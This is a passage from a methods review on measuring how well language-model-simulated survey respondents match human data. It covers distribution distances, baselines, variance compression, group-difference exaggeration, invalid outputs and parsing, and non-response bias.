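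Jensen-Shannon divergence builds on an older measure, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i). KL divergence becomes infinite if people use an option that no synthetic respondent chose, as in this example. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ_i q_i log₂(q_i/m_i)

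With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is 0.18 in the example. Some studies report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.42 here, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

### Measures for ordered scales

The order of the options has no effect on these three measures. Suppose 30% of people answer "strongly agree", and one model simulates all of them as answering "agree" while another simulates them as answering "strongly disagree". If everything else matches, TV is 0.30 for both models, although the second is much further from the human answers.

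Measures for ordered scales use cumulative shares, the proportion of respondents at or below each option. In the example, the cumulative shares at options 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85 for people, and 0, 0.10, 0.70 and 1.00 for the model. Subtracting the model's shares from people's gives gaps of 0.10, 0.20, −0.10 and −0.15. There is no gap at option 5, where both shares are 1.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest absolute gap, 0.20. The 1-Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the sum of the absolute gaps when the options are one point apart. It is 0.55, so the synthetic answers would have to move 0.55 scale points on average to match the human distribution.

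The same gaps explain why the t-test did not detect the difference between the distributions. Their signed sum is 0.05, which is exactly the difference between the means. The model put too few respondents at both the bottom and the top of the scale, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

Wasserstein distance requires a number for each option, so it assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. KS distance requires only an order. Neither suits party choice, because parties have no inherent order, and a "don't know" option can't be placed on a numeric or ordered scale.

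The KS test turns the distance into a p-value, but its standard formula assumes a continuous measurement, such as height, on which no two people tie. A five-point scale produces many ties, and the cumulative shares can differ in only four places, so the largest gap that chance produces is smaller than the formula assumes. The p-value is therefore too high, and the test misses real differences.

With 80 answers in each sample and the shares above, the standard formula gives a p-value of about 0.08, while a calculation that allows for ties gives about 0.01. The chi-squared statistic for the same data is 31, well above the threshold of 9.5. A researcher can get a sound p-value from a permutation test, which pools the answers, randomly reassigns them to the two samples thousands of times, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. Like the other tests, it assumes the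 answers are independent.

### Noise floors and baselines

To interpret a distance of 0.35, a researcher needs to know what a perfect simulation and a crude method without a language model would each score.

The first reference point is the noise floor, the average distance that chance alone produces between two samples from the same population. It is above zero because distances cannot be negative, so chance differences do not cancel out. Two random samples of 400 from the human population in the example would have an average TV of about 0.055. The average would be 0.11 with 100 people in each sample and 0.22 with 25. A study of small subgroups could therefore report a distance of 0.2 even for a perfect simulator.

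Researchers usually estimate the floor by repeatedly splitting the human sample into random halves. This overstates the floor because each half is smaller than the full sample. Splitting 400 people into two groups of 200, for example, gives about 0.078 instead of 0.055.

The second reference point is a baseline. The simplest is a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share. In the invented example, this guess is closer to the human answers than the model is on all four distances:

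| Distance from the human sample | Model | Second human sample of 400 | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.18 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1-Wasserstein (scale points) | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Stronger baselines use human data. One is a demographic predictor, such as Chen and colleagues' lookup table. Another, often a strong one, is last year's survey. A third is to shuffle the human answers among the respondents, which breaks the links between answers and people. If the shuffled answers score as well as the originals on a measure, a good score on that measure is not evidence that the links are right.

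### Studies that used these measures

SimBench, which Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, introduced as a common benchmark, uses the uniform guess as its zero point. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model predicts how a described group divides among the options. One set of 7,167 test cases covers each dataset's participants as a whole, and another set of 6,343 covers narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. The score is

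S = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, uniform))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction as far off as the uniform guess scores 0. The model in the invented example would score −133.

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its error was about 59% of the uniform guess's. Most models scored under 20, and nine scored below 0. The formula doesn't measure the distance between a model's predictions and the uniform distribution, so the top score doesn't support Hu and colleagues' interpretation that the model's predictions were closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one.

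The score also depends heavily on how evenly people's answers are split. If 52% of people say yes and a model predicts 58%, it scores −200, because the uniform guess is off by only 2 points. If 90% say yes and the model predicts 80%, it scores 75, even though its error is larger (10 points instead of 6). An average score over many questions is therefore hard to translate into percentage points.

SimBench found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions where people are divided. Larger models scored higher, but letting a model reason for longer before answering did not help. All 45 models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the top score is probably out of date.

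SSDataBench, a benchmark that Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, goes beyond single questions. It tests 15 models on five kinds of pattern:

- the distribution of one variable
- the association between two variables
- the prediction of an outcome from several variables
- the distribution of life-event sequences
- the association between those sequences and people's characteristics

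The real data come from seven sources, including the General Social Survey, the US Census, the China Family Panel Studies and the British survey Understanding Society. Four of the seven follow the same people over time.

The benchmark reports pass rates from bootstrap tests. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the real respondents, with replacement, to estimate how much a statistic varies by chance. As with a t-test, a poor simulation passes more easily when the survey is small. Xie and colleagues found that the models reduced the variety of real lives to a few simplified types. They gave the models only sparse descriptions of people. Early results suggest that training a model on social science data makes its output more realistic.

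Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, used measures that are easier to interpret. They gave about 8,000 Korean personas to each of two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's EXAONE, and asked whether the person described had used each of eight digital services, including generative AI and YouTube. The personas came from a public collection that matches official statistics but describes no real individuals. Kim and Cho compared the models' answers with those of 8,693 people interviewed in 2024 for the Korea Media Panel Survey.

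Kim and Cho registered total variation distance as their main measure but reported mean absolute error instead, which was 14 to 19 percentage points. For a yes-or-no question, the two measures are equal, and so are the KS and Wasserstein distances. Kim and Cho put little emphasis on significance tests because, with samples this large, a gap of about 2 points would be significant even after adjusting for the survey's unequal weights.

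In the same study, the correlation between the real and synthetic usage rates of the eight services was 0.70 to 0.91. Errors can still be large with correlations this high, because correlation measures whether the more popular services have higher synthetic rates, not whether the rates are right. Kim and Cho divided the sample into 14 groups by sex and age and compared the group that each model overestimated most with the one it underestimated most. The difference between these two errors averaged 50 points for Gemini and 35 for EXAONE, though part of it came from a mismatch between the survey's teenagers and the personas, who were all at least 19. Gemini's errors followed an age stereotype, while EXAONE tended to answer yes too often.

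At the group level, the raw panels did no better than simple baselines. A random 30% of the survey's own respondents, about 2,600 people, had an average error of 3.6 points across the 14 groups, compared with 18.3 for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE.

In the Eurobarometer study, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared four language models with four conventional machine-learning methods trained on other respondents' real answers. The outcomes were three scores, each built from several questions: general attitudes to AI, its perceived effects on working life, and views on specific workplace uses. Because these scores take many values, ties are less of a problem for the KS distance than on a single five-point question. The researchers also measured Wasserstein distance, the difference in means, the ratio of standard deviations, and errors at selected points of the distribution.

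The machine-learning methods predicted individuals best and matched the human means closely, but their predictions were much less spread out than the real answers. Of the language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest individual errors, while others came closer to the spread and shape of the human answers on some outcomes. On the two broader scores, several models ranked age and education groups in much the same order as the survey. Views on specific workplace uses were harder to reproduce. Some samples had the groups in the right order but at the wrong levels, so they showed which groups were more favourable but not how favourable each group was.

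### Variance compression

Variance compression means that synthetic answers are less spread out than human answers to the same question. The usual measure is the ratio of the synthetic standard deviation to the human one. In the five-option example, these are 0.60 and 1.19, so the ratio is 0.50.

The Eurobarometer results show that methods other than language models also compress the spread of answers. A method that returns the best guess for each person will always do this. Suppose age, education and the other persona characteristics explain 10% of the variance in people's answers. If a method returned exactly the right average for every persona, its answers would have a standard deviation only √0.10, or 32%, of the human one, because the other 90% of the variance is among people who share the same characteristics.

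A wider spread is not always an improvement, since D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that it could occur alongside a biased mean or a weak match with individual respondents. The ratio of standard deviations can equal 1 even when the two distributions have different shapes, so a researcher should report it together with a measure of the distance between them.

In an early test, published in 2024, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas copied from 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies. The model rated its feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants on a scale from 0 to 100. Every average rating fell within one human standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient standard. But the ratings varied far too little, especially for racial and religious groups. The researchers then used each dataset to calculate how many people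 a study would need for a 99% chance of detecting the growth in hostility between the parties since 2012. The result was 33 with ChatGPT's ratings and about 300 with the human ratings, partly because hostility grew more in ChatGPT's data, by 12.5 points against 7.8.

### From matching questions to matching people

A synthetic sample can match the human distribution on every question and still combine answers in ways that no real person does. Suppose half of a population supports both a tax cut and a spending cut, and the other half opposes both. If 50% of synthetic respondents support each measure but their two answers are unrelated, the distance between the human and synthetic distributions is zero on both questions. Yet half of the synthetic respondents support one measure and oppose the other, which nobody in the population does.

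Many researchers put each question to the model separately, so the answer to one question has no influence on the next. Hou and Wang (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that this can reproduce every question's distribution for each persona, but it sets the covariance between questions (the tendency of two answers to be high or low together) to zero among respondents with the same persona. Among real people with the same demographics, the covariance is rarely zero because they differ in ways the persona doesn't describe.

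The missing covariance distorts any score that averages several questions. Suppose a researcher averages ten questions, each with a variance of 1. The average has a standard deviation of 0.61 if the correlation between every pair is 0.3, but 0.32 if the answers are uncorrelated. The score is then about half as spread out as it should be, even though the distribution of answers to each question matches the human data perfectly.

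Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, calculated the distance between two respondents as the average difference between their answers to 100 questions. The human data came from the US participants in the World Values Survey and from the 2024 American National Election Studies. Kumagae and Kaneko divided people into hundreds of groups whose members shared up to eight characteristics, such as women in their thirties, and had six models generate 100 respondents for each group. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the same respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

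Their measure, the respondent coverage gap (RCG), takes three steps:

1. For each real person, find the distance to the most similar synthetic respondent. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, the value that only 5% of people exceed.
2. Do the same for the distance from each real person to the most similar other real person.
3. Divide the first figure by the second.

The second step provides a noise floor. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the synthetic respondents with a separate sample of real people, the RCG averaged 1.00 on both surveys. A value above 1 means some real people have no close match in the synthetic sample.

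They also built three baselines from the human data without a language model. The first draws each answer independently from the distribution of human answers to that question. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions. The third, a latent class model, assumes that each group contains two types of people with different answer patterns.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
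|---|---|---|
| Separate human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

Every model did worse than independent draws, which have no connection between one answer and the next. The baselines had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people. To reduce this advantage, they adjusted the models' answers so that the answer shares for each question matched the human ones. The models then did slightly better than independent draws, at 1.13 to 1.15 on the World Values Survey, but still worse than the other two baselines.

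Single-question distances did not reveal the problem. On the World Values Survey, the adjusted models, the baselines and the separate human sample all had an average Jensen-Shannon distance between 0.08 and 0.11, and the adjusted models had the lowest. An existing score for correlations between questions also did not separate good samples from bad ones. Independent draws scored 0.994 on it, against 0.995 for one half of the human data compared with the other. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group does not change the score, so it reflects differences between groups but does not measure how one person's answers relate to each other.

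The models erred in two ways. Some, such as Llama 3.3 70B, produced respondents close to typical people but no match for unusual ones. Others, such as GPT-5.4 nano on the election survey, produced combinations of answers far from those of any real person. To tell these errors apart, the researchers reversed the measure and calculated the distance from each synthetic respondent to the nearest real one.

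Generating more respondents improved the results slowly. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 people, three open models still had RCGs between 1.09 and 1.13, while independent draws had reached 1.00. The larger models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than independent draws on the election survey. Prompts that included all of a respondent's earlier answers reduced the gap for every model, but no setting matched the copula.

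Simulated answers can be too closely related as well as unrelated. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. A single underlying dimension explained a substantially larger share of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. Both errors can occur in the same sample. If a model infers most answers from a persona's politics, the answers will be strongly related across the whole sample but may be unrelated among respondents with identical personas. In the ten-question example, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 would increase the standard deviation of the average from 0.61 to 0.80.

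### A psychometric audit

Psychologists have their own tests for whether a questionnaire measures what it should, and *Plausible but Not Valid* applies them to synthetic respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about organisational change, engagement at work and job performance. They gave 37 models profiles of real respondents and combined six comparisons into one similarity score:

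- the distribution of answers
- the correlations between questions
- the reliability of each scale
- demographic differences
- mediation, the indirect effect of one variable on another through a third
- whether the questions group into the same underlying traits

The best language model scored 0.81, a Gaussian copula fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The copula is a statistical model that takes little compute and has no background knowledge of work or psychology, so the language model's knowledge gave it no advantage in this test. A drawback of a combined score is that researchers must choose its weights, although Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed theirs before generating any answers.

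A simple classifier that tried to distinguish synthetic from human respondents had a median AUC of 0.99, which means that in 99% of pairs with one of each, it rated the synthetic one as more likely to be synthetic. Synthetic respondents also used less of the answer scale. The standard deviation of the answers within one questionnaire was 0.79 for synthetic respondents and 1.19 for people. This compression is in how much one respondent's answers vary from question to question, and is different from the compression between respondents.

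Analyses based on the synthetic answers also gave wrong results. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a regression fitted to synthetic respondents to predict real people, its average R² was −0.14, worse than predicting the human mean for everyone. A regression fitted to real people had an R² of 0.28. Synthetic data produced significant indirect effects on four of seven mediation paths that showed none among people. Telling the models to avoid the biases, or showing them real people's answers as examples, did not eliminate the differences.

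The human sample comes from the first weeks of the Covid-19 lockdown, 76% of the respondents were women, and it was too small to detect most minor demographic differences. Some apparent errors in the models' group differences may therefore be errors in the human benchmark. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the classifier result or the models' narrow use of the scale.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

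Many surveys are meant to compare groups, and a model can match the overall distribution while getting the differences between groups wrong. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other agree with a statement. If a model's simulated figures are 80% and 20%, the overall figure of 50% is still correct. But the gap between the groups is three times its true size, and group membership explains 36% of the variance in the answers instead of 4%.

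The early ChatGPT study shows how such errors affect a standard analysis. The researchers ran regressions on the human and the synthetic ratings to estimate how strongly each characteristic, such as age, race or party, was related to the rating with the others held constant. Of the coefficients from ChatGPT's answers, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So for about 15% of all the coefficients, a researcher would have reached a significantly different conclusion in the opposite direction.

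Newer models have not solved this. Chen and colleagues call the problem demographic over-determination, because the models' answers depend more on demographic identity than people's answers do. They found it for nearly every combination of question and group in both the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B showed it at least as strongly as a small 8-billion-parameter model. It also appeared in Cramér's V, which does not depend on how a researcher numbers the options, so it is not an artefact of treating answer codes as quantities.

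They then simulated a team using the synthetic answers to choose which group to target. The models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and their answers would have led the team to choose the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the World Values Survey, the models produced a division between groups that did not exist among people.

Over-determination can coexist with variance compression. Total variance is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them. A model that gives nearly every member of a group the same answer shrinks the variance within groups, even while it exaggerates the variance between them. If the two errors offset each other, the total variance may look normal.

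The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reports the same pattern. In its tests, synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate demographic differences and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). The report's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, adds that the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. An average error over the whole sample would understate the problem for these groups.

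In experiments, exaggeration varies more with the kind of study. Hou and Wang reanalysed two public collections of human experiments and counted how often GPT-4's estimate of an effect was larger in magnitude than the human one. The share was 68.4% for replications of scenario studies and 52.9% for experiments that used text within a survey. A model equally likely to overstate or understate an effect would score 50%.

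## Invalid outputs: what they are, how often they occur and how studies handle them

The tests in the previous two sections use only a model's valid outputs. An output is invalid if the researcher cannot record it as one of the permitted answers. The validity rate is the number of valid outputs divided by the number requested. Dividing by the number of replies received makes the rate too high, because it leaves out the requests that failed.

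### Kinds of invalid output

Suppose a prompt asks "How satisfied are you with your life, from 1 to 7?" and requests only a number.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "As an AI, I don't have a life to rate." |
| Out-of-range value | "8" |
| Unreadable format | "Pretty happy, all things considered" |
| Hedged or double answer | "5 or 6" |
| Skipped item | A reply that answers questions 1, 2 and 4 but not 3 |
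| Technical failure | An error message or an empty reply |

A model's refusal is different from a simulated person's choice not to answer. If the questionnaire offers "prefer not to say" and the model selects it, the output follows the instructions, and a real respondent might have selected it too.

One mistake can produce several kinds of invalid output. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes an experiment in which roughly 50 of 300 synthetic respondents misaligned their answers to a sequence of four questions. They entered the number meant for a later question under an earlier one and left out the questions in between, producing both out-of-range and missing answers. The misplaced number was out of range only because the earlier question had two options. If both questions had used the same scale, it would have looked valid.

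Technical failures can also go unnoticed in the data. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reports that a review of the text found the phrase "CHATGPT ERROR" in two of the 120 simulations, and that both were replaced with new runs.

### How the parser separates valid from invalid

The validity rate depends largely on the parser's rules. Here is how three parsers handle five replies to the life-satisfaction question. The strict parser accepts a reply only if it is a single number from 1 to 7. The loose parser takes the first such number anywhere in the reply. The third parser is an LLM judge that classifies the reply.

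| Reply | Strict | Loose | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "Answer: 6" | invalid | 6 | 6 |
| "On a scale of 1 to 7, I'd say 6" | invalid | 1 | 6 |
| "5 or 6" | invalid | 5 | depends on its instructions |
| "With 2 small children, I couldn't say" | invalid | 2 | invalid |

The strict parser gives a validity rate of 20% and the loose one gives 100%, but the loose parser recorded a 6 as a 1 and a non-answer as a 2. Readers can see a strict parser's errors in the lower validity rate, but a loose parser's errors enter the data as ordinary answers. A high validity rate is therefore weak evidence of good data unless the study also publishes its parsing rules.

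A parser that reads only JSON, a standard data format, may reject a correct answer if the model adds a sentence before it. Label matching, which searches the reply for the wording of an option, will find "agree" inside "disagree" if it is carelessly written.

An LLM judge handles free text better, but it may have no way to mark a reply invalid. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had each model answer freely, then asked it whether its answer favoured exactly one option and, if so, which. The software allowed only the listed options as output in this step, so the model had to assign even hedged replies to one of them.

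Evidence on how much parsing matters comes mostly from multiple-choice knowledge tests. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses a tolerant parser for its main results, because a strict one may reject clear answers over small differences in format. In *ABCD* (2026), the first extraction rule worked for over 95% of most models' outputs but for only about 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models. Later rules recovered almost all the rest, which a researcher using only the first rule would have discarded as invalid.

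The choice of extraction rule also changes the recorded answers. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five extraction rules to the outputs of five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and the distribution of final answers differed by rule.

Failure rates also vary with the model and the question. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a parser based on text patterns failed on 98.7% of replies to an easy science test from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but on none from several larger models. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it failed on 5.2% of replies to that test and 47.4% of replies to a harder one. A validity rate from one questionnaire may therefore not apply to another, even with the same model and parser.

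### A full account of 9,000 outputs

Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, account for every output they requested. They compared three models (Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra) with survey data on adults aged 18 to 34 and adults aged 65 or older in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Each simulated respondent answered three questions about loneliness, with answers coded 1 to 3, and could choose "prefer not to say".

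The study used three wordings of the prompt and five versions of the task. The model answered as a younger adult in one version and as an older adult in another, and a third gave no age. In the other two, the model estimated how a whole age group's scores were distributed. With three models and four countries, this made 180 cells. Li and colleagues scheduled 50 draws in each, or 9,000 in total.

| Outcome | Draws |
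|---|---|
| Valid | 8,911 |
| Malformed | 70 |
| Technical failure | 12 |
| Skipped item ("prefer not to say") | 5 |
| Invalid value | 2 |
| Refusal | 0 |

Of all scheduled draws, 99.0% produced valid outputs. The researchers read all 72 malformed and invalid-value outputs to check for hidden refusals and found none. They allowed technical retries within a draw but did not repair or regenerate any response.

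Four cells produced 30 of the 89 invalid outputs, about a third, although they contained only 2% of the draws. In all four, DeepSeek answered as an older adult under the second wording, which began "Take the perspective of one adult". These cells, one for each country, had 43, 41, 44 and 42 valid outputs out of 50, or 85% combined. In the other 176 cells, fewer than 1% of outputs were invalid.

These four cells, which had the heaviest losses, contribute to DeepSeek's averages for older adults. They therefore affect the study's most favourable result. DeepSeek was the only model whose simulated younger adults were lonelier than its simulated older adults in all four countries, as in the survey.

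Before the main run, Li and colleagues set a minimum of 45 valid outputs per cell. For cells below that, they kept the averages but withheld the confidence intervals. Their parser rejected usable answers if the model had added formatting marks or extra text around them. Several of the rejected outputs indicated low loneliness, so the exclusions may have biased the averages.

### Validity rates in other studies

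ExploraTwin asked its synthetic respondents 197,000 questions, and 99.60% received an in-range answer on the first run. Of the other 795, 521 were blanks on optional questions, which the platform did not count as failures because people may skip those questions too. The 274 failures were 207 missing answers to compulsory questions and 67 out-of-range answers. As in the loneliness study, the failures clustered, with 95% in two experiments. Reruns and other repairs fixed all but one.

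Losses can be much larger. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) requested 1,000 completed questionnaires on learning habits from each of five models.

| Model | Questionnaires before the range check | After the range check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 984 | 984 |
| LLaMA | 989 | 965 |
| Claude | 893 | 893 |
| Gemini | 882 | 882 |
| Mistral | 607 | 606 |

The range check removed only 25 of the 670 missing questionnaires. These were LLaMA questionnaires with 8s and 9s, which were above the top of the scale, and one Mistral questionnaire with a 71. Most of the missing questionnaires had been lost earlier, from data with problems such as missing identifiers, missing question numbers and text in place of numbers. Reporting only the out-of-range count would have made Mistral look nearly perfect, although almost 40% of its requested questionnaires were missing.

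It is unclear how many studies publish such figures. Ahnert and colleagues write that researchers often report too little about how they obtained answers from a model, but they don't count how often.

### What researchers do with invalid outputs

Each of the common ways of handling invalid outputs rests on an assumption.

| Convention | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Drop the output | The missing answers would have resembled the remaining ones |
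| Drop the whole respondent | One bad answer makes the respondent's other answers unusable |
| Count the output as a wrong answer | Failing to answer is as bad as answering wrongly |
| Discard any run with more than 10% invalid | Smaller losses are harmless, and runs with larger ones are worthless |
| Require a minimum share of valid answers per question | The answers above the minimum represent the missing ones |
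| Drop any question that a model refuses | The remaining questions test the same thing |
| Replace the output | The replacement is what the model would have answered |

Dropping invalid outputs and counting them as wrong give different scores for the same data. Suppose a model returns 90 valid answers out of 100, and 54 of them match the human answers. Its accuracy is 60% if the researcher drops the invalid outputs and 54% if the researcher counts them as wrong. Counting them as wrong penalises the model for parsing errors. It also works only for person-by-person accuracy, not for comparing distributions, because an invalid output does not correspond to any answer option.

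Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid responses as incorrect when they scored individual answers. When they compared distributions, they excluded results with more than 10% invalid values, and they lowered this limit to 1% for one comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models. Excluding results this way can make an unreliable method look better than it is, because it removes the method's worst runs from the average.

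The effect of a 10% limit also depends on whether the researcher applies it to each model or to each cell. In the loneliness study, each model had 3,000 draws. Even if all 89 invalid outputs had come from DeepSeek, its invalid rate would have been 3%, so a limit for each model would have removed nothing. In the four weak cells, 12% to 18% of outputs were invalid, so a limit for each cell would have removed all four.

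*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* kept a question only if at least 10% of the human respondents and at least 10% of the simulated respondents gave valid answers to it. The low minimum makes sense for the human data, because the survey asked some questions only of people who had given a particular earlier answer. For example, three questions about open windows had valid answers from 36% of people. The minimum is a weak safeguard for the simulated data, since a question could lose almost 90% of its answers and still be kept.

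Dropping whole questions can remove the sensitive ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with the European Social Survey, and its main analysis leaves out questions that at least one model refused to answer completely. These included the two questions that people most often declined to answer, which asked for their position on the left-right scale (14.9% did not answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%).

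Researchers can also replace an invalid output by asking again, as ExploraTwin does, or by filling in a random answer, which *ABCD* had to do only once. If many outputs were invalid, random answers would pull the distribution towards equal shares for every option.

### "Don't know" and "refused" among people

Surveys record "don't know" answers and refusals as real responses, but many studies delete them before comparing people with a model. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) examined whether models favour socially approved answers, using ten questions from the American National Election Studies and 5,441 synthetic respondents.

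They removed "don't know", "refused" and similar codes separately for each question, so a person who skipped one question still counted for the others. They then rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 100%. If p_i is the share of people who chose option i and r is the share who gave no substantive answer, the rescaled share is

p_i' = p_i / (1 − r)

The deletions removed about 10% of the human answers, ranging from 0.3% to 13.7% depending on the question. The models never had a "don't know" option.

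Suppose 45% of people favour a policy, 40% oppose it and 15% don't know. Excluding the "don't know" answers and rescaling gives 53% in favour and 47% opposed. If a model that must choose a side also splits 53 to 47, it appears to match the human data perfectly. With the "don't know" answers included, the total variation distance between the model and the human data is 0.15. In general, when a model cannot abstain, this distance is at least r, the share of people who answer "don't know".

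Removing people who gave no answer from the human data can have a large effect compared with the differences that a study measures. If a model matches the rescaled human answers exactly and 10% of people gave no answer, including those people raises the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0 to about 0.05. The best of Chapala and colleagues' three models had an average divergence of 0.090 from the rescaled answers.

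Deleting non-answers is reasonable if the aim is to compare opinions among people who express one, since including them would penalise the model for not choosing an option it was never given. But the result then describes only those people, while the synthetic respondents in this study represented the whole sample. Their characteristics were drawn from all the participants, including those who had said "don't know" to a particular question. Rescaling the remaining answers treats the people who gave no answer as if they would have answered in the same proportions as everyone else.

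Offering models a non-response option makes it possible to measure how much less often they use it than people do, but does not remove the difference. In the loneliness study, the model chose "prefer not to say" in 5 of 5,400 draws, or about 0.1%. In the main human sample, 28 of 1,748 people, or 1.6%, did not answer all three questions. The gap was far wider in the Baltimore survey used for the pre-testing study, where 56% of the residents surveyed knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, while the simulations predicted 4%.

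Offering a "don't know" or refusal option can also change a model's other answers. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which describes software for testing how models respond to questionnaires, reports earlier tests in which researchers removed this option. The share of responses that stayed fully stable was 73% for Llama 3.3 70B and 11% for two small Llama models. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model gives the same opinions without the option as it does when it has the option and doesn't use it. It is safer to offer people and the model the same options, and to report each side's share of non-answers separately from the distance between the remaining answers.

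## What dropping invalid outputs does to the simulated distribution

Deleting invalid outputs narrows a synthetic sample just as deleting non-answers narrows the human data. The answers that remain follow the model's distribution conditional on the output being valid. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, give the formula for any rule that separates valid texts from invalid ones. If P(w) is the probability that the model produces the text w, then once the researcher discards the invalid texts, a valid text has the probability

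P(w | valid) = P(w) / Σ P(w′)

where the sum runs over all valid texts w′. Valid answers therefore keep their proportions to one another. Suppose one persona answers A with a probability of 0.16, B with 0.56 and C with 0.08, and the model refuses the rest of the time. Dividing each figure by 0.80 gives 20%, 70% and 10%. A model that never refuses could produce exactly these shares, and so could one that refuses 99 times in 100. In one of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' tasks, which was to write test files for a database program, only 2 of 500 outputs from a Llama model fitted the required format. Those two are still a correct sample from the conditional distribution, though a tiny one.

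A survey simulation has many personas, and each has its own validity rate. Let π_g be persona g's share of the requested sample, v_g its validity rate, and q_gk the share of its valid outputs that choose option k. After exclusion, the expected share of option k in the whole sample is

Σ_g π_g v_g q_gk / Σ_g π_g v_g

Dropping invalid outputs makes each persona count in proportion to both its intended share and its rate of valid outputs. If the model often refuses to answer as older people, the filtered sample is younger than the one the researcher designed, an error called composition bias.

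### How far the mean moves

Assume for the moment that the model has an answer for every request, even where the output hides it. Let Y be that answer, and let R be 1 if the output is valid and 0 if it isn't. The mean of the answers that survive is E[RY] / E[R], where E stands for the average over all requests. By the definition of covariance, E[RY] = E[R] E[Y] + Cov(R, Y). Dividing by E[R] and subtracting the full mean E[Y] gives the bias:

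E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(R, Y) / E[R]

The denominator is the overall validity rate v. The same quantity equals (1 − v) × (m_valid − m_invalid), the share of lost outputs times the difference between the average kept answer and the average lost one. Losing a modest number of answers that differ a lot from the kept ones can therefore do more harm than losing many that resemble them.

Survey statisticians know this result from human non-response. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit a version of it to Bethlehem (1988, 2009) and note that the covariance is hard to estimate because doing so requires answers from the people who didn't respond. The response rate is a poor substitute for the covariance. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between non-response rates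 and bias. It also describes two Pew surveys, one with a 25% response rate and a slower, more thorough one with 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons.

The validity rate does limit the damage, though. If ρ is the correlation between R and Y, the bias in standard deviations of Y is

ρ × √((1 − v) / v)

With ρ = 0.3, the bias is 0.03 standard deviations at a validity rate of 99%, 0.13 at 84% and 0.24 at 60%.

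### An exclusion that hides an error

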